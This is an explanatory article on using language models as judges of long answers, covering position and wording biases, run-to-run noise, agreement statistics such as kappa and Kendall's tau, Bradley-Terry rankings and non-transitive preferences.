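# Using a language model to rank long answers: how order, wording and repetition change the result, and how well it matches human raters

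## How a language model ranks long answers, and how its rankings are checked

A large language model can read two reports and state which is better. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Companies and universities rely on it to rank competing AI systems, select training data and test whether a change to a model improved its answers. Here, "judge" means the grading model together with the instruction it receives. Wei, He and colleagues (2024) define it the same way in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, reasoning that language models react more strongly than people do to how an instruction is worded. The texts being compared are called "candidate answers", and the models or products that wrote them are called "systems".

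Suppose a councillor asks two systems whether a town of 20,000 people should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. One system returns 3,000 words on purchase prices, battery life in winter and the local power grid, and recommends a phased replacement over eight years. The other returns 2,500 words, better organised and with more sources, which recommend buying the whole fleet at once and never mention the grid. The instruction to the judge might read:

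> Below are a question and two reports. Decide which report better serves the person who asked. Look at accuracy, coverage and clarity. Give your reasons in a few sentences and finish with one word: A, B or tie.

A program pastes the question and both reports under this instruction, sends everything to the model, and takes the last word of the reply as the verdict. The instruction does not specify how to weigh omitting the power grid against better sourcing, and two sensible readers could disagree about it.

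The texts in the test collection from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) average more than 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas answers in earlier collections for testing judges typically averaged under 500. In texts of more than 9,000 tokens, a judge has to assess overall organisation, depth across several subtopics and whether distant sections contradict each other.

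### Why long answers need a judge at all

A program can mark a sum or a multiple-choice question against an answer key, but the bus question has no key because many different reports would be good. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. They can give similar scores to "The town should replace its buses now" and "the town should not replace its buses now", which differ by only one word. They can also give a low score to an excellent report because it uses different words from any reference.

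People can compare long answers, but they do it slowly. The experts recruited for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) needed 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports, so a hundred such comparisons would take about 80 hours of expert time.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method and gave it its first systematic test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, though several groups, including theirs, had already tried it informally. They gathered human preferences in two ways. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, spread evenly over eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors question two anonymous models and vote for the better reply; it collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast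 about 3,000 votes on answers from six models, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same answers. Because language-model judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, the team ran each comparison in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict changed with the order.

When neither side called a tie, GPT-4 and a human picked the same MT-Bench answer 85% of the time, while two humans did so 81% of the time. On a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with humans 87% of the time. These results led to the claim that made the method popular, which is that GPT-4 matches human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with each other.

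The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human raters is an average over easy and hard pairs. Agreement ran from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart. A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority, so 85% against 81% between people doesn't mean that GPT-4 was a better grader than a person. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees (33%), while a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three people (67%).

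### Three formats for judging

The bus example is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and names the better one or calls a tie. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a score, for instance from 1 to 10. In listwise ranking, it sees several answers at once and puts them in order. Human studies use the same formats. For example, the experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues gave gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports, with ties allowed.

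The first difference between the formats is how much the judge must read. Comparing every pair of n systems takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, which is 15 for 6 systems and 190 for 20. Pointwise scoring of 20 systems takes 20 readings per question. A listwise ranking of four answers covers six pairs at once, but four reports of 9,000 tokens put 36,000 tokens into a single prompt.

Pointwise scoring takes less compute but is less precise. Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Pointwise scoring also produces ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score answers on a nine-point scale. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%.

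Much of the lost information could be recovered from the probabilities that a language model computes for every possible score before it outputs one. These probabilities can be used to calculate an average score instead of taking the most likely one. In one example, 5 was the most likely score for both of two short stories, but their averages were 3.84 and 3.31. Among pairs that GPT-4o had scored as equal, the answer that the benchmark marks as preferred had the higher average 72% of the time. GPT-4o did somewhat better when comparing pairs, while the smaller models often did better when scoring answers one at a time.

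### From verdicts to a ranking

Pointwise scores turn into a ranking by averaging. For pairwise verdicts the simplest summary is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a system wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Win rates mislead when systems face different opponents. Take three systems, X, Y and Z, and these verdicts:

| Pair | Comparisons | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 30 | X wins 20, Y wins 10 |
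| Y against Z | 100 | Y wins 80, Z wins 20 |
| X against Z | 0 | none |

Y has won 90 of its 130 comparisons (69%), and X has won 20 of its 30 (67%). Y ranks first by win rate because 100 of its comparisons were against a weak opponent, although X won two-thirds of the comparisons between X and Y.

The usual repair is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every system a strength s and assumes that

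P(X beats Y) = s(X) / (s(X) + s(Y)).

If Z has a strength of 1, Y must have a strength of 4, because it beat Z in 80% of comparisons and 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. X beat Y in two thirds of comparisons, so its strength must be 8, since 8/(8 + 4) = 0.67. The order is therefore X, Y, Z. The model also predicts that X would beat Z with probability 8/9, or 89%, although the two were never compared.

Most software works with the logarithms of the strengths, here about 2.08, 1.39 and 0. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) gives the chance that X beats Z as 1/(1 + e^(z − x)), where x and z are the logarithms of their strengths. When every pair has been compared, usually no set of strengths reproduces all the results exactly, so a logistic regression finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable.

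Chatbot Arena ranks language models this way, though it first used Elo ratings, the older system used in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the method's assumptions. The comparisons must be a fair sample of each system's performance, and a chain of comparisons must link every system to every other. Preferences must also be transitive, meaning that if X tends to beat Y and Y tends to beat Z, X must tend to beat Z. A judge that preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would violate this last assumption, and the fitted strengths would not show the cycle.

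Even a sound fit produces scores with some chance error. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model in Chatbot Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models between them. A company that privately tests many variants and publishes only the best one benefits from this error, and such selection violates the assumption of fair sampling. People cast the votes in Chatbot Arena, but the same arithmetic applies to verdicts from a language model judge.

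### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same items. Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match. It can be high even when the judge's verdicts don't depend on the text. If humans prefer the newer of two systems on 85 out of 100 questions, a judge that picks the newer system every time has 85% raw agreement.

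Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. In the example above, it is 85%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. If the humans and the judge each choose A half the time and B half the time, and match on 85 of 100 items, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70.

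Ties change the picture a good deal. Here is an invented set of 100 items on which humans call 20 ties and the judge hardly any:

| | Humans: A | Humans: B | Humans: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: A | 34 | 5 | 9 | 48 |
| Judge: B | 5 | 34 | 9 | 48 |
| Judge: tie | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

Both "85% agreement" and "kappa of 0.5" describe this judge correctly. Excluding the 20 items that humans called ties, the judge matches the humans on 68 of 80, or 85%. With ties included, it matches them on 34 + 34 + 2 = 70 of 100. Chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.48 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.392, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.392)/0.608, or about 0.51.

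This is close to what happens on MT-Bench. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judge models on it and found that kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for each. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to the chance correction, with a baseline of one third for three labels. The correction explains only part of the gap, because 85% agreement with that baseline gives a kappa of 0.775. Much of the difference arises because their raw figure leaves out the items that humans called ties, while their kappa includes them.

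In the original 2023 MT-Bench data, agreement between GPT-4 and humans falls from 85% to 66% when ties are included. If chance agreement is one third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. Two humans agreed 63% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 by the same rough calculation. A moderate kappa can therefore reflect disagreement among people as well as errors by the judge.

### Kendall's tau

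Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings, whereas raw agreement and kappa compare single verdicts. It equals the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If humans rank four systems W, X, Y, Z and a judge ranks them W, Y, X, Z, five of the six pairs match and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

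*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for systems that research a question on the web and write a report, gives a real example. It compares a human ranking of seven systems with an automatic one, which scored reports against written criteria. The two rankings agree on the first four places. The model Hy3 is fifth in the automatic ranking and seventh in the human one, and the other two systems are in the same order in both. Only the two pairs that match Hy3 with those systems are reversed, out of 21 pairs in total, so tau is (19 − 2)/21 = 0.81.

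With only seven systems, tau changes in large steps, and one more reversed pair would have lowered it to 0.71. Small differences in tau between two judges therefore mean little when each has ranked only a few systems.

### Wrong verdicts, right ranking

Agreement on single items is verdict-level agreement, and agreement between the resulting rankings is system-level agreement. The two can lie far apart. Let three systems meet on 100 questions per pair, and let a judge get a random 30% of the verdicts wrong, measured against the human ones:

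| Pair | Human verdicts | Judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 70 to 30 | 58 to 42 |
| Y against Z | 70 to 30 | 58 to 42 |
| X against Z | 80 to 20 | 62 to 38 |

The judge is wrong on 90 of 300 items. If the two answers appear in random order in the prompt, so that the labels balance out, its kappa is only 0.40. Its errors narrow the gaps between systems X, Y and Z, but it still ranks them in the same order as the humans do, so tau is 1.

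If the number of errors stays the same but all 30 errors between X and Y favour Y, perhaps because the judge rewards Y's style, that pair becomes 40 to 60. Y now has 118 wins in total and X has 102, so Y ranks first. Verdict-level agreement is still 70%, because it counts the errors and can't show that their direction decided the ranking.

Published results show the same split. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges graded answers from nine systems on which people had already voted. The median kappa was low, at 0.217, but the median tau was fairly high, at 0.667. Hwang and colleagues found that the rank correlation with experts was 0.25 on single questions and at least 0.40 when comparing whole systems.

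*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that a judge's performance on single items does not always carry over to the rankings it produces, so a judge used to build a leaderboard should be tested on rankings. A high tau, which measures agreement between rankings, is also weak evidence that a judge can pick the better of two particular reports.

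### Repeating itself, being swayed, being right

Much confusion about judges comes from running together three questions that need separate experiments.

Test-retest disagreement is the share of items whose outcome changes when the judge runs again with an identical setup. Measuring it requires no human verdicts.

To test whether irrelevant features affect a judge's verdicts, the experimenter changes one such feature, such as the order of the answers or the phrasing of the instruction, and checks whether the verdicts change more than they do when the same prompt is repeated. A judge can be consistent when a prompt is repeated and still be biased by these features. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its own verdicts, yet it preferred the answer in one of the two prompt positions about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected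 of an unbiased judge.

Randomness can also make a bias look smaller than it is. Wei and colleagues measure position bias as the judge's accuracy when the answer that humans prefer comes first, minus its accuracy when that answer comes second. If one verdict in ten flips at random in either order, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 16. They correct for this before reporting the bias.

A judge that always chose the report with more citations would make the same choice every time, regardless of the order of the answers, but it would be right only as often as the better report had more citations. Testing whether a judge is right therefore requires an outside standard, and the choice of standard can change the result. The MT-Bench collection records which answer people preferred, while the JudgeBench collection records which answer is objectively correct. Of the 21 judges that Norman and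 colleagues compared by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

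## What theory says about when verdicts flip and when rankings survive

A simple model shows how a judge can change many single verdicts and still rank systems correctly. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, extend the Bradley-Terry model with terms for the order of the answers and for their presentation. With a further term for the wording of the instruction, the model gives a rule for comparing two answers, A and B. The judge picks A if

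margin + position offset + wording offset + noise > 0

and picks B if the sum is negative. The margin is positive when the judge prefers the text of A and negative when it prefers the text of B. The position offset is +p when A comes first and −p when B does, so a judge with a positive p favours whichever answer comes first. The wording offset is the push that a particular phrasing gives. For example, "which report is better?" might help the longer report slightly more than "which report do you prefer?" does. Noise is random and takes a new value on every run.

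### Which verdicts change

Ignoring wording and noise, the sum is m + p when A comes first and m − p when B comes first, where m is the margin and p is the position offset. Swapping the answers changes the verdict only if these two sums have opposite signs, which requires m to be smaller than p in size. Similarly, rewording changes a verdict only if the new offset changes the sign of the sum.

In the table below, the judge has a position offset of 0.5, and the reworded instruction pushes every sum 0.4 towards B.

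| Margin | A first | B first | A first, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +2.5: A | +1.5: A | +2.1: A |
| +0.3 | +0.8: A | −0.2: B | +0.4: A |
| −0.2 | +0.3: A | −0.7: B | −0.1: B |
| −1.5 | −1.0: B | −2.0: B | −1.4: B |

The pairs with large margins keep their verdicts throughout. Both near-ties change with the order, and one of them also changes with the wording.

Noise also affects near-ties most. In the Bradley-Terry version of the model, the judge picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−S)), where S is the sum without the noise. If S is 2.5, it picks A 92% of the time, and two identical runs disagree 14% of the time. If S is 0.3, it picks A 57% of the time, and two identical runs disagree 49% of the time.

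The share of verdicts that change therefore depends on the items as well as on the judge. Without noise, a judge with a position offset of 0.5 changes every verdict if all the margins are below 0.5, and none if they are all above it. If two judges were tested on different items in separate studies, we can't tell from the results which judge is more stable.

Real offsets can be large. Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimated them for 15 judges on the scale used above and found values from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat, which favours the second answer, to +1.74 for the small model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an offset of +1.42, so it would pick the first of two equally good answers about 81% of the time. It still found the best five of 30 answers in all three sets it was given. The team ran each pair in both orders, so the offset helped each answer as often as it hurt it.

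### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose system X should win 55% of its comparisons with system Y. A judge that gets a random 20% of verdicts wrong would give X an expected win rate of 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53%. Another judge makes no random errors but favors Y, perhaps because Y formats its answers better. It gives Y a fifth of the comparisons that X should win, so X's expected win rate is 0.55 × 0.8 = 44%.

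| Judge | Expected win rate of X | Chance that Y ranks first, 100 items | Chance that Y ranks first, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 55% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| Random errors on 20% of items | 53% | 27% | 3% |
| Lean towards Y | 44% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The leaning judge makes 11 errors per 100 comparisons and the noisy judge makes 20. Even so, adding more items makes the noisy judge's ranking more likely to be right and the leaning judge's ranking more likely to be wrong.

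Repeating each comparison has a similar effect. If the noisy judge makes independent errors on each run, a majority vote over five runs cuts its error rate from 20% to about 6% and brings the win rate of X to 54.4%. Repetition does not correct the leaning judge, because it gives the same wrong verdicts on every run.

Averaging verdicts over both orders of the answers can remove position offset, but not a bias towards elaborate prose, because an elaborate answer is elaborate in every comparison. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that a judge with this bias misorders two answers whenever the quality gap between them is smaller than the advantage it gives to elaboration, however many comparisons it makes.

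They also prove that comparisons alone aren't enough to measure the judge's lean towards elaborate answers. Suppose every elaborate answer is a little better than previously thought, and the lean is weaker by the same amount. Every predicted verdict stays the same, so the data fit both accounts equally well. The team gained no information about the lean when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. They gained some when they showed the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, because the two versions are equal in quality by design.

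As Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a judge that raises or lowers every system's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change when the judge's bias differs between systems, and that difference can depend on how good the systems are.

In their most extreme case, the judge is weaker than the systems it grades. Suppose the judge answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, its answers serve as the key, and every system gets those 80% right plus some more. A system with 85% accuracy matches the judge on those 80% and on the 15% that both get wrong, so it scores 95%. A system with 95% accuracy scores only 80 + 5 = 85%, so the judge ranks the systems in exactly the wrong order. Long reports have no yes/no key, but something similar could happen when a report makes a correct point that the judge treats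 as false.

In the worst case, a judge that usually agrees with humans can still rank two systems in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with humans on a share r of items for every system, that rate alone guarantees the order of two systems only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, the gap must exceed 30 points. Leading systems often differ by a few points at most, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%.

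The guarantee has to allow for errors that all favor the same system. Real judges' errors are usually less one-sided, but they aren't purely random either. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, for between 26% and 70% of system pairs, three of the five judges failed to settle on the system that human raters preferred, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

### Telling wording apart from noise

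When a verdict changes after rewording, the cause may be the wording or noise. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separates the two by running each of two wordings twice. It subtracts the judge's average agreement between runs of the same wording from its agreement between the two wordings.

A short derivation shows what this difference measures. For one item, let p_k be the probability of verdict k under the first wording and q_k its probability under the second. Two independent runs of the first wording agree with probability Σp_k², and two runs of the second agree with probability Σq_k². One run of each agrees with probability Σp_k q_k. Since (p − q)² = p² − 2pq + q², it follows that

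Σp_k q_k − ½(Σp_k² + Σq_k²) = −½ Σ(p_k − q_k)².

The figure for a whole test is the average of this quantity over the items. Suppose the judge picks A with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under the other. Agreement across the wordings is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Self-agreement is 0.82 under the first wording and 0.58 under the second, which averages 0.70. Agreement across the wordings is therefore 0.04 lower than average self-agreement, and this gap equals half the sum of the squared differences in probability, ½(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04.

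Apart from sampling error, the result can never be positive, and it is zero only if both wordings produce identical probabilities on every item, which is almost never true. A statistical test that rejects zero therefore mainly shows that the experiment was large enough to detect a difference, so Bellibatlu and colleagues ask whether the loss of agreement exceeds 0.02.

The squaring also makes the loss hard to interpret by itself. For a choice between A and B, a loss of 0.02 could mean that the probability of A shifts by 14 percentage points on every item. It could also mean that the verdict reverses completely on 2% of items and stays the same on the rest, which is much less of a problem in practice.

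Noise can hide sensitivity to wording, just as it hides position bias. In the next table, rewording always moves the sum from +1 to −1, and only the amount of noise differs.

| Noise scale | Probability of A, before and after rewording | Self-agreement | Agreement across wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88%, 12% | 0.790 | 0.210 | −0.580 |
| 1 | 73%, 27% | 0.607 | 0.393 | −0.214 |
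| 5 | 55%, 45% | 0.505 | 0.495 | −0.010 |

The noisiest judge's verdicts barely agree across repeated runs of the same prompt, so changing the wording can lower agreement only slightly. Taking a majority vote over many runs reduces the noise and makes the effect of wording visible again, because the vote will settle on A under one wording and B under the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results where self-agreement is below 0.90.

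*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a real judge when lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The researchers had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 items under 48 wordings. As the temperature fell from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed dropped from 35% to under 1%, while their measure of how much verdict probabilities vary between wordings rose from 0.011 to 0.054.

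A cruder version of the measure, which treats the frequencies in four calls as the true probabilities, stayed at 0.055. With so few calls, chance differences between wordings look like real ones, and the drop in this noise happened to offset the rise in wording sensitivity. A team using the cruder measure would have concluded that temperature did not affect wording sensitivity.

### Cycles and the choice of baseline

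The model so far assumes transitive preferences, but a real judge can violate that assumption. A judge that decides each comparison by the most noticeable difference may prefer report A to B for accuracy, B to C for organisation, and C to A for coverage.

Systems can also form a cycle even when the judge is consistent on each question. Suppose the judge ranks the systems X, Y, Z on one third of the questions, Y, Z, X on another third and Z, X, Y on the rest. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two thirds of the questions.

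Cycles matter because some leaderboards save money by comparing every system with one fixed baseline. In this example, the choice of baseline decides the winner:

| Baseline | Win rate of X | Win rate of Y | Win rate of Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 33% | 67% | Z, X, Y |
| Y | 67% | 50% | 33% | X, Y, Z |
| Z | 33% | 67% | 50% | Y, Z, X |

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions whose leaderboard uses GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline. They compared systems in groups of three, running each comparison twice in each order. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4% of instructions when the three systems were far apart and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23% however far apart the systems were.

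Most of these cases were mild. The team counted a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and their definition of non-transitivity includes inconsistent ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. Without the tie band, GPT-4-Turbo's rate of non-transitive cases fell to between 0.25% and 2.9%, and it was still highest for closely matched systems. Position bias explained part of the problem, since non-transitive cases were more common where swapping the answers moved the judge's preference further. Some remained even where all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap.

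When the team averaged over all instructions, they found no full cycles among 20 systems, but the rankings still depended on the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied when compared directly, but their order changed with the opponent. Against Llama-3-70B, GPT-4-Turbo won 67% of the time and GPT-4o won 68%, while against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. Using each of the 20 systems as the baseline in turn gave 20 different rankings, and only 20% of systems held the same place in all of them.

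A round-robin, in which every system meets every other, makes the ranking depend less on any one opponent. An odd result against Claude 3 Opus then counts as one match-up among 19. In the three-system example above, all three systems would get the same score, which is reasonable for a perfect cycle.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the round-robin results and compared the ranking with the human one from Chatbot Arena. With both methods adjusted for answer length, Kendall's tau rose from 0.821 with the fixed baseline to 0.863. For 20 systems, that means 13 of the 190 pairs were in the wrong order instead of 17. This modest gain took 190 comparisons per question, while a fixed baseline needs 19. A variant that needs fewer comparisons, because it matches each new system against opponents near its own level, did almost as well. Neither design removes a judge's bias towards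 a particular style, because the bias affects every match-up.

### What reliability coefficients describe

Some researchers have described judges with reliability coefficients borrowed from educational testing, which are attractive because they need no human labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that these coefficients can't isolate the judge's contribution when one judge uses one prompt.

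One of them is KR-20, named after Kuder and Richardson. It applies when a judge checks each answer against K yes/no criteria:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the criteria / variance of the total scores).

It is high when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others. That happens in a set that mixes excellent and terrible answers but not in a set of similar ones, whoever does the grading.

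Zhu tested this on 210 short science answers built from known true elements and distractors, so the correct verdict on each of ten criteria was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers and got 4.72% of the individual criteria wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have scored about the same, so a KR-20 of 0.52 is not evidence that the judge was mediocre.

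The close match was partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered within certain questions and answers, which raised KR-20. Had the errors fallen independently, it would have averaged 0.470. Zhu's simulations show more firmly how much KR-20 depends on the range of quality in the set. With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, widening that range moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 20% error rate on a varied set scored about the same (0.457) as one with a 10% error rate on a narrower set (0.451).

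Two other borrowed statistics fail for different reasons. The dependability index measures how far scores lie from a pass mark, and it was 0.54 to 0.68 for the error-free verdicts. Livingston-Lewis accuracy treats the ten criteria as a sample from a larger pool and estimates whether an answer would be classified correctly against the whole pool. It was 0.75 to 0.85 for the same verdicts. Both statistics were therefore lower for error-free verdicts than the real judge's actual accuracy, which was 90% to 96% on pass-or-fail decisions.

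Zhu used one judge and artificial short answers, so the exact values won't carry over to long reports, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Isolating the judge's contribution requires either known correct verdicts or an experiment that varies the judge or its prompt.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Correcting a judge's bias requires some human verdicts to measure it. The usual procedure takes the judge's average score for a system over many items and adds the average difference (human score minus judge score) on a smaller set graded by both. Dorner and colleagues calculated the maximum number of human verdicts this can save.

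Their result depends on ρ, the correlation between human and judge scores for one system, where each score is 1 for a pass or a win and 0 otherwise. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected estimate is no more precise than an estimate from human verdicts alone that uses 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many of them. They prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with humans at least half the time but no more often than the system succeeds. The factor is then at most 2, so a job that needs 1,000 human verdicts without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

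High agreement doesn't get around this limit, because a judge that gives every item the same verdict can reach it without adding any information.

The proof assumes that the items graded by humans are a random sample and that the estimate is unbiased and ignores the content of the questions. More selective sampling might save somewhat more human grading. A judge can also save more when judging a task is much easier than doing it. For the standard correction, if the judge makes ε times as many errors as the system, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes a tenth as many errors could save a factor of up to 20. In the tests by Dorner and colleagues, GPT-4 stayed below a factor of 2 for every system on MT-Bench. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, judges with yes/no scores exceeded 2 only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

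The accuracy condition fits pairwise comparisons less well, because there a system's score is its win rate. For example, the condition isn't met when a system wins 55% of the time and the judge agrees with humans 85% of the time. The general formula still applies, and if the judge's errors are equally likely in either direction, it gives a largest possible factor of about 1.2 at 70% agreement, 1.95 at 85% and 5.2 at 95%.

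## Experiments that ask the same judge the same question again

Sending a judge the same request several times measures the noise term of the model above directly, provided that nothing else varies between runs.

### Why an identical request can get a different verdict

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. At temperature 1, the draw uses these probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens more strongly, and temperature 0 always selects the likeliest. A judge that explains itself before its verdict needs many such draws, and an early draw can affect all the later ones. In the bus example, one run might start by discussing the power grid and choose the report that covers it, while another might start with the sourcing and choose the other report.

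Hosted models often give different text for the same request even at temperature 0, which ought to give the same text every time. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, trace this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of that batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same request can therefore get slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one ranks as most likely, and the text diverges from there.

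The team asked the model Qwen3-235B for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This change slowed a test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running models on one's own hardware. In 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. People who use a hosted judge usually can't turn on such a mode.

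### Fifty verdicts on each question

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1. The 29 questions came from ten categories, including writing, coding and ethics. GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer in each pair and GPT-4o wrote the other. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and the judges gave the two sets of answers average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The results therefore describe hard cases, and the verdicts would probably be steadier on a typical mix of answers.

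Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of trials that went against the most common verdict on a question. It averaged 13.6% over the two judges but varied widely between questions, and the judges' medians were 4% and 6%. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on 11 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14. Each judge had eight questions (28%) with flip rates above 20%, which accounted for about three quarters of its minority verdicts. Coding, writing and reasoning questions tended to be the least stable, but with two to four questions per category the differences were not statistically significant.

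The highest flip rate, 56%, could exceed 50% because this question had three possible outcomes. GPT-4.1-mini called a tie in 44% of trials, which made "tie" the most common verdict, and split the other 56% between the two answers.

A flip rate also differs from test-retest disagreement, which is the chance that two runs of the same question give different verdicts. If 20% of trials go to the minority verdict, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. Applying this formula to each question in Yagubyan's tables gives a test-retest disagreement of about 18% for both judges.

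Some of the flip rate may come from the order of the answers rather than from randomness in the judge. Yagubyan shuffled the order between trials, which stops it from favouring one answer but means that order effects can raise the flip rate. Suppose a perfectly repeatable judge always picks the first answer when two answers are close. Shuffling splits its votes roughly evenly, so its choices on those questions look random. If this happened on three questions in ten, the average flip rate would be about 13% even with no randomness in the judge. Yagubyan's paper uses the label A both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer, so we can't tell from its tables how much of the flip rate comes from order.

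In a rerun at temperature 0 with ten trials per question, the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One question still reached 50% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to variation in the hosting service, but the same doubt remains, because a position preference combined with shuffled answers could also produce a 50% flip rate.

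Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating every combination of wording and answer order. Variation between identical calls made up 76% of all disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 88.5% for the open model GPT-OSS. For Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, answer order was the largest source of disagreement.

Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer separately, 50 times. The gap between the two average scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini on a ten-point scale, yet the same judges often named a winner consistently. This doesn't establish Yagubyan's conclusion that forcing a choice amplifies differences that don't exist. Both answers scored near the top of the scale, where there is little room for a gap. The significance test compared the systems' scores over all 29 questions, so a lead on some questions could cancel a deficit on others. Scoring answers separately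 can also miss small differences, as Zheng and colleagues warned. A single score is also unreliable, since differences between repeat runs accounted for 45% of the variance in scores and the margin of error for one score was about 1.2 points.

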